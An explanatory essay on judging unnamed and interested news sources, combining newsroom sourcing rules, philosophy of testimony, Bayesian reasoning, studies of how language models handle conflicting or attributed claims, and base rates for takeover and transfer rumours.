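# Teaching language models to weigh anonymous and interested sources in contested news

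## What a model has to judge when a source is unnamed

News organisations often publish claims from people they do not identify. When insiders at a government or company could lose their jobs for speaking openly, reporters replace their names with a phrase such as "two officials briefed on the matter", known as the attribution line. Readers have to use this line to decide how much to believe. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in effect have to do the same when somebody asks them about the news.

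Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister will resign before the end of the month, citing only an unnamed government official. Within the hour, the minister's office denies the story, and somebody asks a chatbot whether the minister is going. This is a small example of contested news, in which informed parties contradict each other in public and outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

### From the official to the answer

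An unnamed official knows more than the reporter or the reader about where a claim came from. The official may have been in the room when the minister announced the decision, heard about it from a colleague, or guessed it from an emptied diary. The reporter learns some of this by asking, and also knows things the reader won't see, such as the official's name and job and who contacted whom first. The Online News Association's ethics guide *Confidential sources* counts "How do you know that?" among the most important questions in journalism. It also advises more caution with a source who volunteers a story than with one who needed persuading. Even for a major story, a reporter may not see the evidence firsthand. According to Northeastern University's *Anonymous sources*, the New York Times reporter who broke the news of a memo by James Comey, the former FBI director, never saw the document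 and only heard parts of it read aloud.

The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* points out that usually at least one editor, as well as the reporter, learns the source's name. Newsroom rules govern what that editor checks. The published story leaves out most of what they know, but it includes an attribution line whose wording the reporter and the source have negotiated. The Associated Press, in *when is it ok to use anonymous sources*, wants the description to be as specific as possible, but a frightened source will want a broad one, which can fit very different people. In 2018 the New York Times ran an essay by "a senior official in the Trump administration", and many readers pictured a cabinet member. The writer turned out to be Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff to the Homeland Security secretary. Rossi (2021), in *Can We Trust Anonymous Sources?*,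 uses this case to show how an accurate label can still mislead.

When other outlets pick the story up, RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, a guide for broadcast journalists, tells them to name the outlet that had it first and to describe that outlet's sources as clearly as they can. Outlets are less strict in practice. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a copy detector over 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Newspapers may also cut a news agency's credit line when they edit its copy. A reader who finds the resignation story in five places may therefore be unable to tell that all five rely on the same official.

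In the next step, retrieval, a chatbot with web access sends a query to a search engine and places a handful of the resulting pages or passages in front of the user's question before it writes an answer. A passage may start after the paragraph that attributes the claim, and the search may find the morning's story but miss the denial. Some systems also condense each page first. In the forecasting set-up of *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a model reduces each article to at most eight bullet points, under instructions to keep specific details and avoid vague statements. The instructions don't tell it to record who made a claim, so it may drop "a government official", one of the vaguest phrases in the resignation story.

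Attribution can also be lost at the last step, when the model writes its answer. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three chatbot tools questions about a set of TikTok documents and read the 40 answers sentence by sentence. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they turned an attributed opinion into a general statement, such as by presenting a senator's view from a hearing as an uncontested fact about TikTok. The same error turns "an official told the newspaper that the minister will resign" into "the minister will resign".

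### Who is speaking, and what exactly they assert

People use "anonymous source" for two different situations. The official in the example is an unnamed source, known to the reporter but not to the reader. A truly anonymous source is a caller or social media account whose identity even the reporter does not know. Both the Online News Association and Rossi hold that journalists should not publish on the word of such a person alone, though a tip from one can start an inquiry. The difference matters for a model because a reporter has at least had the chance to judge an unnamed source.

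An interested source gains or loses by whether a claim is believed, but is not necessarily dishonest. Suppose an unnamed official says a minister has resigned, and the official belongs to a faction that wants the minister out. The official has a motive to invent a resignation, but also to leak a real one before the minister has second thoughts. The minister's office is an interested source too. A source with nothing at stake can still be wrong because of a faulty memory or a bad guess. A source's motive is therefore a reason to give its claim less weight, and how much less depends on the case.

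"An official said that the minister will resign" is also a different claim from "the minister will resign." *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), a paper on how well language models track who is committed to what, illustrates the difference with a sentence in which a company says that it is phasing out some routers. The writer commits only to the company having said this and leaves open whether the phase-out is real, while the company commits to the phase-out itself. If the minister stays in office, the newspaper's account of what the official said may still be accurate. The official may even have told the truth, if the minister changed course after the leak.

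Philosophers have argued for centuries about when a hearer is justified in believing something because someone said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides most of them into two camps. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. They argue that without this requirement, one could justifiably believe any blogger on any website. Non-reductionists think hearers are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. They often cite the example of a visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions. The visitor knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems entitled to believe the answer.

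The two camps disagree about what to do when one knows nothing about the speaker. News readers usually know more than that, because they have the outlet, the subject and the attribution line. In the resignation case they also have a denial, which both camps count as a reason for doubt, though neither says how much doubt is warranted.

### How far the report should move a reader

Bayes' rule supplies one. It needs a prior, which is the probability a reader gives to the claim before taking the report into account, and a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the report is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

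odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the minister has had a bad month, and one in five ministers in such trouble resigns. The prior probability of resignation is then 20%, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like this one would appear with probability 0.8 if the minister were about to resign, and with probability 0.2 if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives even odds, so the estimated probability of resignation rises from 20% to 50%.

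The same calculation for 100 ministers in this position gives 20 who will resign and 80 who will stay. Reports appear before 16 of the 20 resignations, and 16 of the 80 who stay are falsely reported to be resigning. That makes 32 reports, half of them true. A report that is four times as likely to appear when it is true is decent evidence, but here it is still as likely to be false as true because far more ministers stay than resign.

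These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.08 and 0.02 would have changed the reader's belief by the same amount. The 0.2 has to cover everything that can produce a false report, whether lies, honest mistakes or changes of mind, and it is smaller when a newsroom rejects bad tips. The prior matters as much as the source does. For a popular minister with no known troubles and a prior of 2%, the same report would raise belief only to about 8%, whereas a prior of 60% would rise to 86%.

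The denial needs its own likelihood ratio. Some offices deny every resignation until the letter is signed. If this office would deny a true story as readily as a false one, its denial has a ratio of 1 and the reader stays at 50%. If it usually says "no comment" when a story is true, a flat denial should lower the reader's estimate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a minister resigns cannot show if 50% was a good estimate, but a model's probabilities can be checked over many claims for calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the claims prove true, so that, for example, about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

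A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell good reports from bad ones, and vice versa. Suppose 50 of 100 reports from unnamed sources come from people close to the events, and 40 of those prove true. The other 50 come from people passing on gossip, and 10 of those prove true. A model that answers 50% every time is well calibrated, because half of the 100 reports are true, but it can't tell which reports are more likely to be true. A model that answers 95% for the first group and 60% for the second discriminates between them but is far too confident about both. It should answer 80% for the first group and 20% for the second.

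Blanket trust and blanket dismissal both give the wrong probability, and both treat a well-placed insider the same as a gossip. A model that takes every such report as fact will sound certain in all cases like the minister's and be wrong in half of them. A model that ignores unnamed sources uses a likelihood ratio of 1, so its estimate stays at 20% for claims that come true half the time. Dismissal does extra harm in the areas where sources are named least often. The News Literacy Project warns against it because officials who know about secret or sensitive government business will hardly ever speak on the record.

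Correcting one fault can cause the other. One prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* tells the forecasting model to be sceptical of single-source reports, and that news coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". This is a sensible guard against speculative columns, but a model that followed it to the letter could leave the probability of the resignation at 20%, as if the official had never spoken.

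### How the claim reaches a language model

The resignation story can reach a model through its training data or through a page it retrieves. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Whatever the model retains of a news article is stored in those weights, with no separate record of who said what.

Attribution seems to count for little during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 40,000 machine-written documents built around a false fact. They then rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody recognisable. These changes made no difference to how fully the model adopted the falsehood. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents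 were false did little to stop the model from adopting the more plausible falsehoods. However, these documents all agreed with one another, unlike coverage of a contested story.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come closer to that situation. They trained small models on mixtures of a true and a false version of the same facts. When the false version made up 10% of the texts, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when it made up half of the texts, and to over 55% when it made up 90% or more. The share of unclear answers barely changed, so the models mostly switched from one answer to the other, whereas a careful reader of conflicting accounts would have become less sure.

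A model's training stops at a cut-off date, so it can get today's news only by retrieval, and that news may contradict what it learned in training. It may have learned that a minister is in office and then retrieve a report that the minister has left. It may also be unable to tell which information is more recent. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok-4 gave its cut-off as November 2023, although its knowledge ran to late 2024.

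In the simplest tests, models almost always follow the retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single unsourced false sentence before questions drawn from a set of 450, mostly about films, books and similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered from memory, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. Part of this is instruction-following more than credulity, since a sentence placed before a question looks like material to use in the answer, but chatbots receive retrieved pages in much the same way.

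Other experiments give less consistent results. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models and found that rewording the question alone shifted the balance between memory and supplied text by tens of percentage points. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) draws on work in which supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time. Those facts, such as who holds a ministry, are the ones for which an update is most often right.

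Retrieved pages can also contradict each other, as the newspaper and the minister's office do. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. A ranking by type of source would not settle the resignation anyway, because a newspaper is on one side and a government office is on the other.

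A model also has to judge the attribution line, if it is still attached to the claim. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared how far models shifted their stated probabilities when a prompt asserted a claim and when it only reported that someone had said it. The reported version reduced the shift by roughly 5 to 25%, which is small given that the models knew nothing about the speaker. In all seven set-ups, it also made models more likely to shift away from the claim, as though hearsay were evidence against it. The test used no named speakers or officials, so it cannot show how models would respond to a claim attributed to "a government official".

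*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a system should choose which source to trust in such conflicts as an open research question. Many existing tests reward a model simply for following the supplied text, or simply for resisting it. The paper proposes asking the same question under three conditions, with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide, and counting both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer. The resignation story fits the third condition, where a good answer gives the official's claim and the denial and puts the chances at about even.

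## What anonymity removes and what newsroom checks restore

If an official publicly announces that a minister will resign and the minister stays, colleagues will remember the mistake and reporters will call somebody else next time. An official who tells a newspaper the same thing without being named to its readers risks much less, and the readers know it. In *Anonymous Assertions*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2013) uses this observation to argue that hearers may expect less of anonymous speakers. He was thinking mainly of the internet, where often nobody stands between the speaker and the reader. In a newsroom, somebody does stand between them, which weakens his argument but does not refute it.

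### Goldberg's argument

Goldberg counts a speaker as anonymous to an audience when three conditions hold: nobody in the audience is in a position to know who produced the message, the speaker can reasonably expect this to stay so, and both are true because something hides the speaker's identity. The third condition excludes a writer whose name is on the cover of her book but whose readers never look at it. Goldberg presents these conditions as sufficient for anonymity but doesn't claim they cover every case. Anonymity depends on the audience, so the official in the resignation story is anonymous to the newspaper's readers but not to the reporter.

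The argument has five steps:

1. Assertion has an epistemic norm, which is a standard for what a speaker must know or have evidence for. Philosophers disagree about whether the norm requires knowledge or only good evidence, and Goldberg leaves that open.
2. All competent speakers know about this norm, and know that others know. An assertion therefore carries an implied promise that the speaker is in a position to know. This is why "How do you know?" is a fair reply, and why it would be odd to answer it with a shrug.
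3. The promise alone does not justify belief. Hearers also need to be alert to signs of lying or incompetence, and they rely on the fact that careless claims can cost people their jobs, reputations or friends. This pressure grows with the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.
4. Anonymity disables most of these penalties, because nobody in the audience can connect the claim to a person. It also deprives hearers of much that they would use to judge the speaker, such as background, manner and likely motives.
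5. Speakers and hearers both know this. Hearers therefore have a general reason to doubt anonymous assertions as a class, and need more before they can justifiably believe one.

An official can tell one person something true face to face and send the same claim to an equally well-informed person in an unsigned message, and perhaps only the first has good enough grounds to believe it. The official knows just as much in both cases, but the second person is less able to find out how much the official knows.

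Specific evidence can outweigh the general doubt about anonymous sources. A reader who knows a subject well may see that a claim is too plausible to be a lucky guess. Potter's *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink* mentions a rare case of truly anonymous sourcing, in which the New York Times received parts of Donald Trump's tax returns in an unmarked package. Reporters can check the figures in a tax return without knowing who sent it.

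Philosophers dispute the first step most. Some deny that assertion has a norm at all, and others accept a norm but deny that it concerns knowledge or evidence. A news reader probably doesn't need this step. If anonymous speakers face few consequences for a false claim, they have less reason to check what they say, whatever norm, if any, governs assertion. In terms of Bayes' rule, anonymity raises the probability that a report will appear if its claim is false. Estimating the size of that increase requires records of which stories turned out to be true.

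### Anonymity and default trust

Goldberg tries to stay neutral on whether hearers need positive reasons to believe what people tell them. Reductionists think they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. A newspaper reader can hardly meet the local requirement directly when the source is an unnamed official, because the reader doesn't know whether that official was right last time. The global requirement is easier to meet but less useful, because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. For example, knowing that most people tell the truth about their taste in music is little help in judging a leak about a government cabinet.

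Non-reductionists think hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. If Goldberg is right, anonymity is such a reason. Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg, also require that hearers would have noticed if something had been wrong. Goldberg imagines coming across a well-written, consistent website about an unfamiliar place, with no apparent bias. A visitor probably wouldn't have noticed if its author had made everything up, and an invented resignation story could likewise look just like a real one.

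Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, had already asked what the dispute means for speakers. Reductionism puts pressure on them to give up some of their anonymity, since hearers need grounds for trusting them, while the rival view does not. Matheson worried that philosophers can't give secure advice about anonymity online unless they can settle the dispute. That worry is less serious for contested news, such as the disputed resignation, because the two sides partly agree about cases where hearers know that testimonies conflict.

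In *Sincerely, Anonymous*, Paterson (2020) emphasizes the act of hiding more than the audience's ignorance, and counts speech as anonymous when somebody intentionally prevents the audience from identifying the speaker. The first edition of *Frankenstein*, published without Mary Shelley's name, was anonymous in this sense, and we can ask who hid her name and why. An ancient text whose author's name was lost over time is not anonymous, because nobody hid the name. Language models encounter both situations. When retrieval cuts off the paragraph that names a source, the name is missing by accident, so its absence is not evidence about the source's motives.

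Paterson also distinguishes anonymity that speakers mark openly, for instance by wearing a mask or leaving a letter unsigned, so that listeners can adjust their confidence in what is said. An attribution line in a news story likewise tells readers that a source is anonymous. If a chatbot drops the line, the user can no longer tell that the claim came from an unnamed official.

### What protection from reprisal adds

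Goldberg grants that people often have good reasons to hide their identity, most commonly fear of retribution from the powerful. In *Trustworthiness and Truth*, Karen Frost-Arnold builds on such cases to argue that more accountability online can leave people knowing less. Real-name rules deter liars, but they also silence people who know something and would suffer for telling it. Her examples include citizen journalists who report on drug violence in Mexico, some of whom have been murdered, and HarassMap, which lets victims of street harassment in Egypt report it anonymously.

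Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on whether a reader cares most about avoiding false beliefs or about gaining true ones, a distinction Frost-Arnold draws. In the earlier example of 100 troubled ministers, newspapers published 16 true reports of resignation and 16 false ones. Suppose the newspapers now insist on names, and officials report a resignation for only 2 of the 20 ministers who are resigning and 1 of the 80 who aren't. Two-thirds of the published reports are then true, up from half, but readers hear nothing about 18 of the 20 resignations. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false beliefs might accept that, but one who wants to know what the government is doing probably wouldn't.

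Frost-Arnold thinks the choice is rarely so stark, because people who fear reprisal can also use anonymity to point out other people's errors. It can also get them a fairer hearing. For example, readers who would dismiss a woman's criticisms as emotional may take the same criticisms seriously when they don't know who wrote them.

People do still abuse anonymity. Frost-Arnold cites a count in which vandalism made up 4% of edits to Wikipedia, with anonymous users responsible for 97% of it. Another study put the anonymous share of page versions at around 31%. The two don't match exactly, but together they suggest that about one anonymous edit in eight was vandalism. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the 97% figure that most anonymous edits were vandalism. A reader who remembers several false stories from unnamed sources can make the same mistake by concluding that most such stories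 are false.

The risk of reprisal also doesn't justify anonymity for every source. Kelly McBride, the public editor who investigates listeners' complaints about journalism at NPR, the American public radio network, describes "authorized leaks" in *Is NPR using more anonymous sources in the Trump II era?* (2025). Politicians release these leaks to see how the public reacts. Nobody will punish an official for a leak their own superiors ordered. Anonymity then mainly lets a government drop a leaked proposal if people dislike it.

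The Online News Association advises reporters to promise confidentiality more readily to vulnerable sources than to powerful ones. But a source can be both, as in its example of Mark Felt, the "Deep Throat" of the Watergate stories. Felt was associate director of the FBI, yet he was taking a risk by confirming wrongdoing that involved the White House.

### The newsroom as a security wall

Goldberg suggests that a "security wall" might keep a speaker anonymous and the claim believable. The wall is a person or group that knows who the speaker is, lets only worthy claims through, and takes responsibility for them. A newsroom with proper checks is such a wall. An anonymous official is still accountable to a reporter and an editor, who can ask awkward questions and refuse to use the official again, and readers can hold the newspaper responsible for what it prints.

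This works only if the newsroom takes responsibility for the claim. Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, makes Reuters alone responsible for the accuracy of information from unnamed sources. BBC journalists, by contrast, must make clear that an anonymous allegation comes from the source and not from the BBC, according to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, a summary of the BBC's policies by a consortium of news organisations. A reader of such a story can infer that the BBC judged the allegation fit to broadcast, but not that the BBC vouches for its truth.

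Reporters can also abuse anonymity themselves. KPBS's *'USA Today' Cuts Use of Anonymous Sources* (2005) recounts how Jack Kelley, once a star reporter at USA Today, fabricated quotes and entire stories and hid some of the inventions behind unnamed sources. An editor who never asks for a source's name can't tell whether the source exists. The New York Times has a "hard-and-fast rule" that at least one editor must know the source's specific identity before publication. The rule appears in a March 2016 staff memo that Poynter (2016), the website of a journalism training institute, published in full.

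### What the editor checks

An editor with the resignation story on the desk would first ask whether the official is offering information at all. The Associated Press rulebook (AP, 2024) allows unnamed sources only for information vital to the report, and excludes opinion and speculation. That rule might admit "the minister has written a resignation letter" but would exclude "the minister is finished". The Online News Association explains that reporters can verify information elsewhere, but the value of an opinion depends entirely on who holds it.

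The editor would then ask whether the paper could get the story another way. If a colleague of the official will speak on the record, or the letter itself is available, the paper doesn't need the unnamed official. The Times memo calls anonymity "a last resort".

Newsrooms also check how the official knows. AP wants a source in a position to have direct knowledge. Ashford-Grooms (2025) explains in *Who said that?* that NPR's editors ask whether sources are who they say they are and whether they could know what they claim to know. Reuters tells its journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. An official who has read the letter should pass this check, unlike one who noticed an emptied diary.

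The source also needs a reason to stay anonymous. At NPR, editors ask whether the source faces consequences that could damage their life or livelihood. Guidelines in Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, call for evidence of real jeopardy, not just the writer's assumption that the source would be "more comfortable" without a name.

Who approves the use of an anonymous source depends on how much of the story relies on that source. Under the 2016 memo, one of three top Times editors had to approve any story whose main news came entirely from anonymous sources, in a conversation about that story alone. The memo said any resulting delay was partly intended. A department head or deputy approved every other use. NPR leaves the decision to specific senior editors, and the BBC leaves it to its director of editorial policy, who considers the public interest, the source's credibility and whether the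 journalists have sought a response.

Newsrooms don't always require a second source, though readers often assume that one has confirmed the story. AP routinely requires more than one independent source for material from anonymous sources. The Times memo asks for reliable information, "ideally" corroborated or from a source the paper knows has first-hand knowledge. In exceptional cases, and with special authorisation, Reuters will publish a story from a single unnamed source if it trusts the source and the source has direct knowledge. It also forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one, so the plural in a Reuters story should mean there were at least two.

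The last step is to word the description of the source. NPR's policy is to give a clear, specific reason for the anonymity and to describe the source as fully as it can without making the person identifiable. AP also gives the source's motive when it is relevant. Safety limits how much a story can disclose. *Journalist's tool kit for working with vulnerable sources* (McBride, 2025) advises reporters who have promised complete anonymity to remove any details that might undermine that promise. A vague description may therefore indicate a frightened source as easily as one poorly placed to know the facts.

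All these checks make false reports less likely to get into print. They also stop some true ones, such as a correct tip that nobody else will confirm. The Times accepted that it would lose an occasional scoop this way.

### On background, deep background and off the record

Before an interview, the reporter and source may also agree on what the reporter can do with the information. "On the record" means the reporter can publish it with the source's name. "On background" means the reporter can publish it with a description in place of the name. McBride reports that NPR often confirms other newsrooms' stories on background and then cites "White House officials". "Deep background" usually means the reporter can use the information but can't attribute it to anyone, even vaguely. "Off the record" means, for most journalists, that the reporter can't publish it at all, according to the Ethics and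 Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*.

Even experienced journalists disagree about these terms, so the Initiative tells reporters to avoid them and agree with the source on the exact description to use, such as "a person who worked in the Clinton White House". The San Francisco Chronicle requires reporters to discuss with the source how the story will identify that person and who else will know their name.

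Deep background is the hardest form of anonymous sourcing for a reader or a model to spot because the claim appears without attribution, as though the reporter had witnessed the event. AP's rules leave little room for this, since its journalists must attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves.

A confirmation on background can also mislead by looking like a leak when it is closer to a press release. If White House officials anonymously confirm a story about the White House, the reader is getting the institution's own account of itself. AP complains that paid spokespeople too often ask for anonymity simply because giving their names is inconvenient, and it urges its journalists to push back.

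### How far newsrooms follow their rules

*Use of unnamed sources drops from peak in 1960s and 1970s* (Duffy and Williams, 2011) provides the longest record of practice. It covers 14 days of front pages from the New York Times and the Washington Post in one year of each decade from 1958 to 2008. In 1958, about a quarter of the stories used unnamed sources. Poynter (2011) reported that the share climbed to almost half in 1978 and was back at about a quarter by 2008. The Hub@TTU's *Anonymous source use falls in print rises in broadcast journalism* (2015) gives the counts as 76 stories in 1958 and 111 in 1978. The share nearly doubled while the count rose by less than half because the front pages carried fewer stories in 1978.

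Among stories with unnamed sources, the share using labels as vague as "reliable sources" fell from 34% in 1958 to under 3% by 2008. The standard for identifying a source wasn't especially strict, though. Matt Duffy explained in iMediaEthics' *NYT, Wash Post Use Fewer Anonymous Sources Now than 40 Years Ago* that "government source" counted as too vague, but naming a department or agency counted as some level of identification.

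Reporters were slower to explain why they had withheld a name. Through 1998 fewer than 10% of the stories gave a reason, and in 2008 just over 25% did. *Reasons for Veiled Sources Spike after 2004 Scandals* (Gladney, Shapiro and Ray, 2013) reports a steep rise in these explanations at the same two papers after the Kelley affair, the similar case of Jayson Blair at the New York Times, and the new newsroom policies that followed. Duffy and Williams found that reporters independently checked what unnamed sources told them in most cases, and that this hardly changed over the 50 years.

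The study did not judge whether the stated reasons were good, and some were not. Clark Hoyt, then the Times ombudsman, found an article about apartment lobby decoration that quoted a visitor calling one lobby "a den of hell". The paper had withheld the visitor's name "for fear of offending the hostess". Hoyt also reported that journalism students at Columbia University had found that the paper broke its own guidelines on anonymous sources in four cases out of five.

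Making approval harder seems to reduce the number of unnamed sources. USA Today's editors reported that anonymous sourcing fell 75% after the Kelley affair, to about one article a day. iMediaEthics' *New York Times Says Anonymous Sources have Dropped 30%* reports that Phil Corbett, one of the Times editors who signed the 2016 memo, told staff four months after it that anonymous sourcing had dropped 30%. Both papers were counting their own stories, and a lower count doesn't show that editors vetted the remaining sources better.

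Some local papers went further. The editor of the Longview News-Journal in Texas told the Sun Journal that her paper had not used an anonymous source in ten years. The Great Falls Tribune in Montana had strict rules for its own stories but decided case by case whether to print agency stories with unnamed sources. A model therefore shouldn't treat an agency story as having met a strict newspaper's rules just because it appears on that newspaper's website.

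McBride's check of NPR in November 2025 is more recent but contains no counts. She searched the archive for phrases such as "not authorized to speak publicly" and saw no obvious increase in their use in White House and Congress coverage compared with the Obama and Biden years. Other NPR desks were using more unnamed sources because more of the people they interviewed feared retribution. This method favors the newsroom, since a search for the usual explanations misses stories that give no explanation.

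McBride also discusses a story that might satisfy every rule and still not give readers enough information to judge it. In April 2025 NPR reported, citing an anonymous source, that the White House was looking to replace Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Six months later Hegseth was still in the job. NPR stood by the report, saying that the White House had looked at replacements but Hegseth had survived. That may well be right, since the White House could have looked for a replacement without choosing one. But McBride argues that if the sources had been named, readers could have worked out how close those sources were to Trump, and so how close Hegseth came to losing the job. She wanted NPR to go back to its sources and add a note to the story.

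### Reading an attribution line

Readers can't see the vetting, so they have to judge a source by the attribution line. The weakest kind is "according to an anonymous source", which the Ethics and Journalism Initiative gives as an example of what to avoid, in a story about a company that will file for bankruptcy the next day. Readers learn only that the newspaper has a source it won't name. That source could be the finance director or someone who overheard two employees in a lift, so readers have to judge the claim by the outlet's rules and track record.

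NPR offers a better example, "a senior State Department official" who went unnamed because he "was not authorized to speak to the media". Readers learn his employer, his rank and his reason for anonymity. If that reason is true, the leak was not authorised. Readers still don't learn how he knows what he told the reporter, and senior officials hear gossip too. They also don't learn his motive, because a lack of authorisation explains why he withheld his name but not why he spoke.

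The Initiative's improved version of the bankruptcy line, "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing", is stronger than either. It reveals less about the person, who could be a director, a lawyer or an assistant, but it shows exactly how they know. That rules out second-hand gossip, provided the newspaper checked. The report could still be false if the person lied or misread the papers, or if the board changed its mind overnight.

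By this standard, "a government official" is a weak attribution for the resignation story, and "an official who has read the minister's resignation letter" would be a strong one. The stronger attribution should usually give a reader more confidence in the story, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the official belongs to the faction that wants the minister out.

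## Base rates and track records

The base rate for a kind of news story is the share of such stories that prove true. Readers can't infer it from an attribution line, even a strong one, so somebody has to collect a large number of these stories and wait to see how they turn out. Company takeovers suit this kind of count because newspapers often report that one company may buy another, usually without naming their sources, and a year later the target has either received an offer or it hasn't.

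### What became of 501 merger rumours

Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, collected 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011. They searched a news archive covering the 33 largest US newspapers for articles that combined a word such as "takeover" with one such as "rumor" or "talks", then read the results and discarded irrelevant ones. Because newspapers repeat each other's rumours, the researchers traced each story's citations back to an article that cited no other outlet, even if it had appeared in a small or foreign paper. They then searched the preceding week for anything earlier. The 501 rumours produced 2,142 articles, more than four per rumour.

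Of the original stories, 92% did not identify where the rumour came from. These include stories that cited unnamed sources and stories that mentioned speculation without citing anyone. About half of all the stories described only speculation, and the rest described talks, an offer or some other concrete step.

The researchers then looked for each company in a database of merger bids. A public bid for the company followed 167 of the 501 rumours (33.3%) within a year, whether or not the deal later went through. The share falls to 27.5% for bids within six months and 15.8% for bids within one month. Only 15% of the stories correctly named the bidder, partly because many named no bidder, and 8.4% both named the right bidder and came true within a month.

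None of these figures shows how many stories were false when they appeared, because two companies may have been in talks and then failed to agree. Ahern and Sosyura could not observe private talks, so they looked at public bids and found that bidders were no more likely to withdraw from deals for well-known companies than from deals for obscure ones. This supports their comparisons between the two groups, but it does not show how many of the 334 unfulfilled rumours described real negotiations.

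### Which rumours came true

The study also estimated how much each feature of a story changed the odds of a bid, with similar features held constant. A report that the companies were in talks had 3.7 times the odds of one that described only speculation. Mentioning a specific price nearly doubled the odds, and each additional possible bidder raised them by about 10%. Each additional hedging word per hundred, such as "maybe" or "appears," cut the odds by more than half.

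These multipliers work like the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. If a purely speculative rumour has a 25% chance of coming true (odds of 1 to 3), an otherwise identical story reporting talks would have odds of about 1.25 to 1, or a 55% chance.

The odds of a story coming true were 1.8 times as high when the reporter specialised in the company's industry. Stories by older reporters and those with journalism degrees also came true more often, but major awards made no clear difference. Schmidt (2025) found in *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* that takeover rumours came true more often when the institutions that owned the company's shares traded those shares frequently.

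Rumours about famous companies were less likely to come true. The odds were 1.65 times as high for a company without one of the world's most valuable brands as for a company with one. Ahern and Sosyura suspect that newspapers accept weaker stories when many readers will care about them. In 1993, for example, the Seattle Times ran a front-page story about General Electric possibly buying Boeing, then the dominant employer in the area, but General Electric never made a bid.

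Identifying the source had no detectable effect on a story's accuracy, but only about 40 of the 501 stories identified one, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Companies denied 19 of the rumours. The odds that these were accurate were roughly a third of the odds for rumours on which the company declined to comment, but with so few cases, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

Investors could partly tell true takeover rumours from false ones. On the day a rumour was published, share prices rose by 6.9% for companies that later received a bid and by 3.0% for those that did not, after adjusting for market movements. Investors also trusted the rumours too much, because the average company's shares then lost 1.4% over the next ten trading days. In the terms used for language models, investors had some discrimination but poor calibration.

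### Accuracy in other fields

Other counts of takeover rumours give quite different base rates. *Does Speculative News Hurt Productivity?* (Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues, 2021) cites several in which 70% to 90% of rumours came to nothing. *Short selling on corporate takeover rumors can pay off* (Bloomberg News, 2011) found that buyers had acquired 104 (14.5%) of the 717 companies that were the subject of takeover rumours between 2005 and 2010. The rate was higher in *Clearly Heard on the Street* (Pound and Zeckhauser, 1990), which counted only rumours that led a well-known Wall Street Journal column and reflected a consensus among analysts. It found 42 between 1983 and 1985, and 18 of those companies (43%) received a bid within a year. A model that looks up "the accuracy of takeover rumours" should therefore check which rumours were included and what counted as success.

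Football transfers offer larger samples. The BBC runs a daily column of transfer rumours from other outlets. The BBC's *January transfer window* checked almost 800 of these rumours from one summer and found that just over a third came true. Runsewe, Latifi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Key Factors to Identify Misinformation*, used a language model to extract the player and clubs from each rumour in a later year of the column, and automatically matched them against actual transfers. They counted 542 true rumours and 1,948 false ones, an accuracy of 21.8%.

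*Football Misinformation Matrix* (2021) followed four European sports outlets through January 2020. Between 30% and 55% of the transfer rumours on their websites came true, depending on the outlet. Average accuracy rose to about 70% when the study also counted reports of completed deals. Leibniz-HBI's *Every Third Media Coverage of Transfers in the German Bundesliga Is Wrong* describes a study of all transfer coverage in five German publications, which found that about two-thirds of 2,132 articles were correct. Counting all coverage, not just rumours, may help explain this high figure. Many of the transfers went ahead after players, advisers or managers had clearly denied them.

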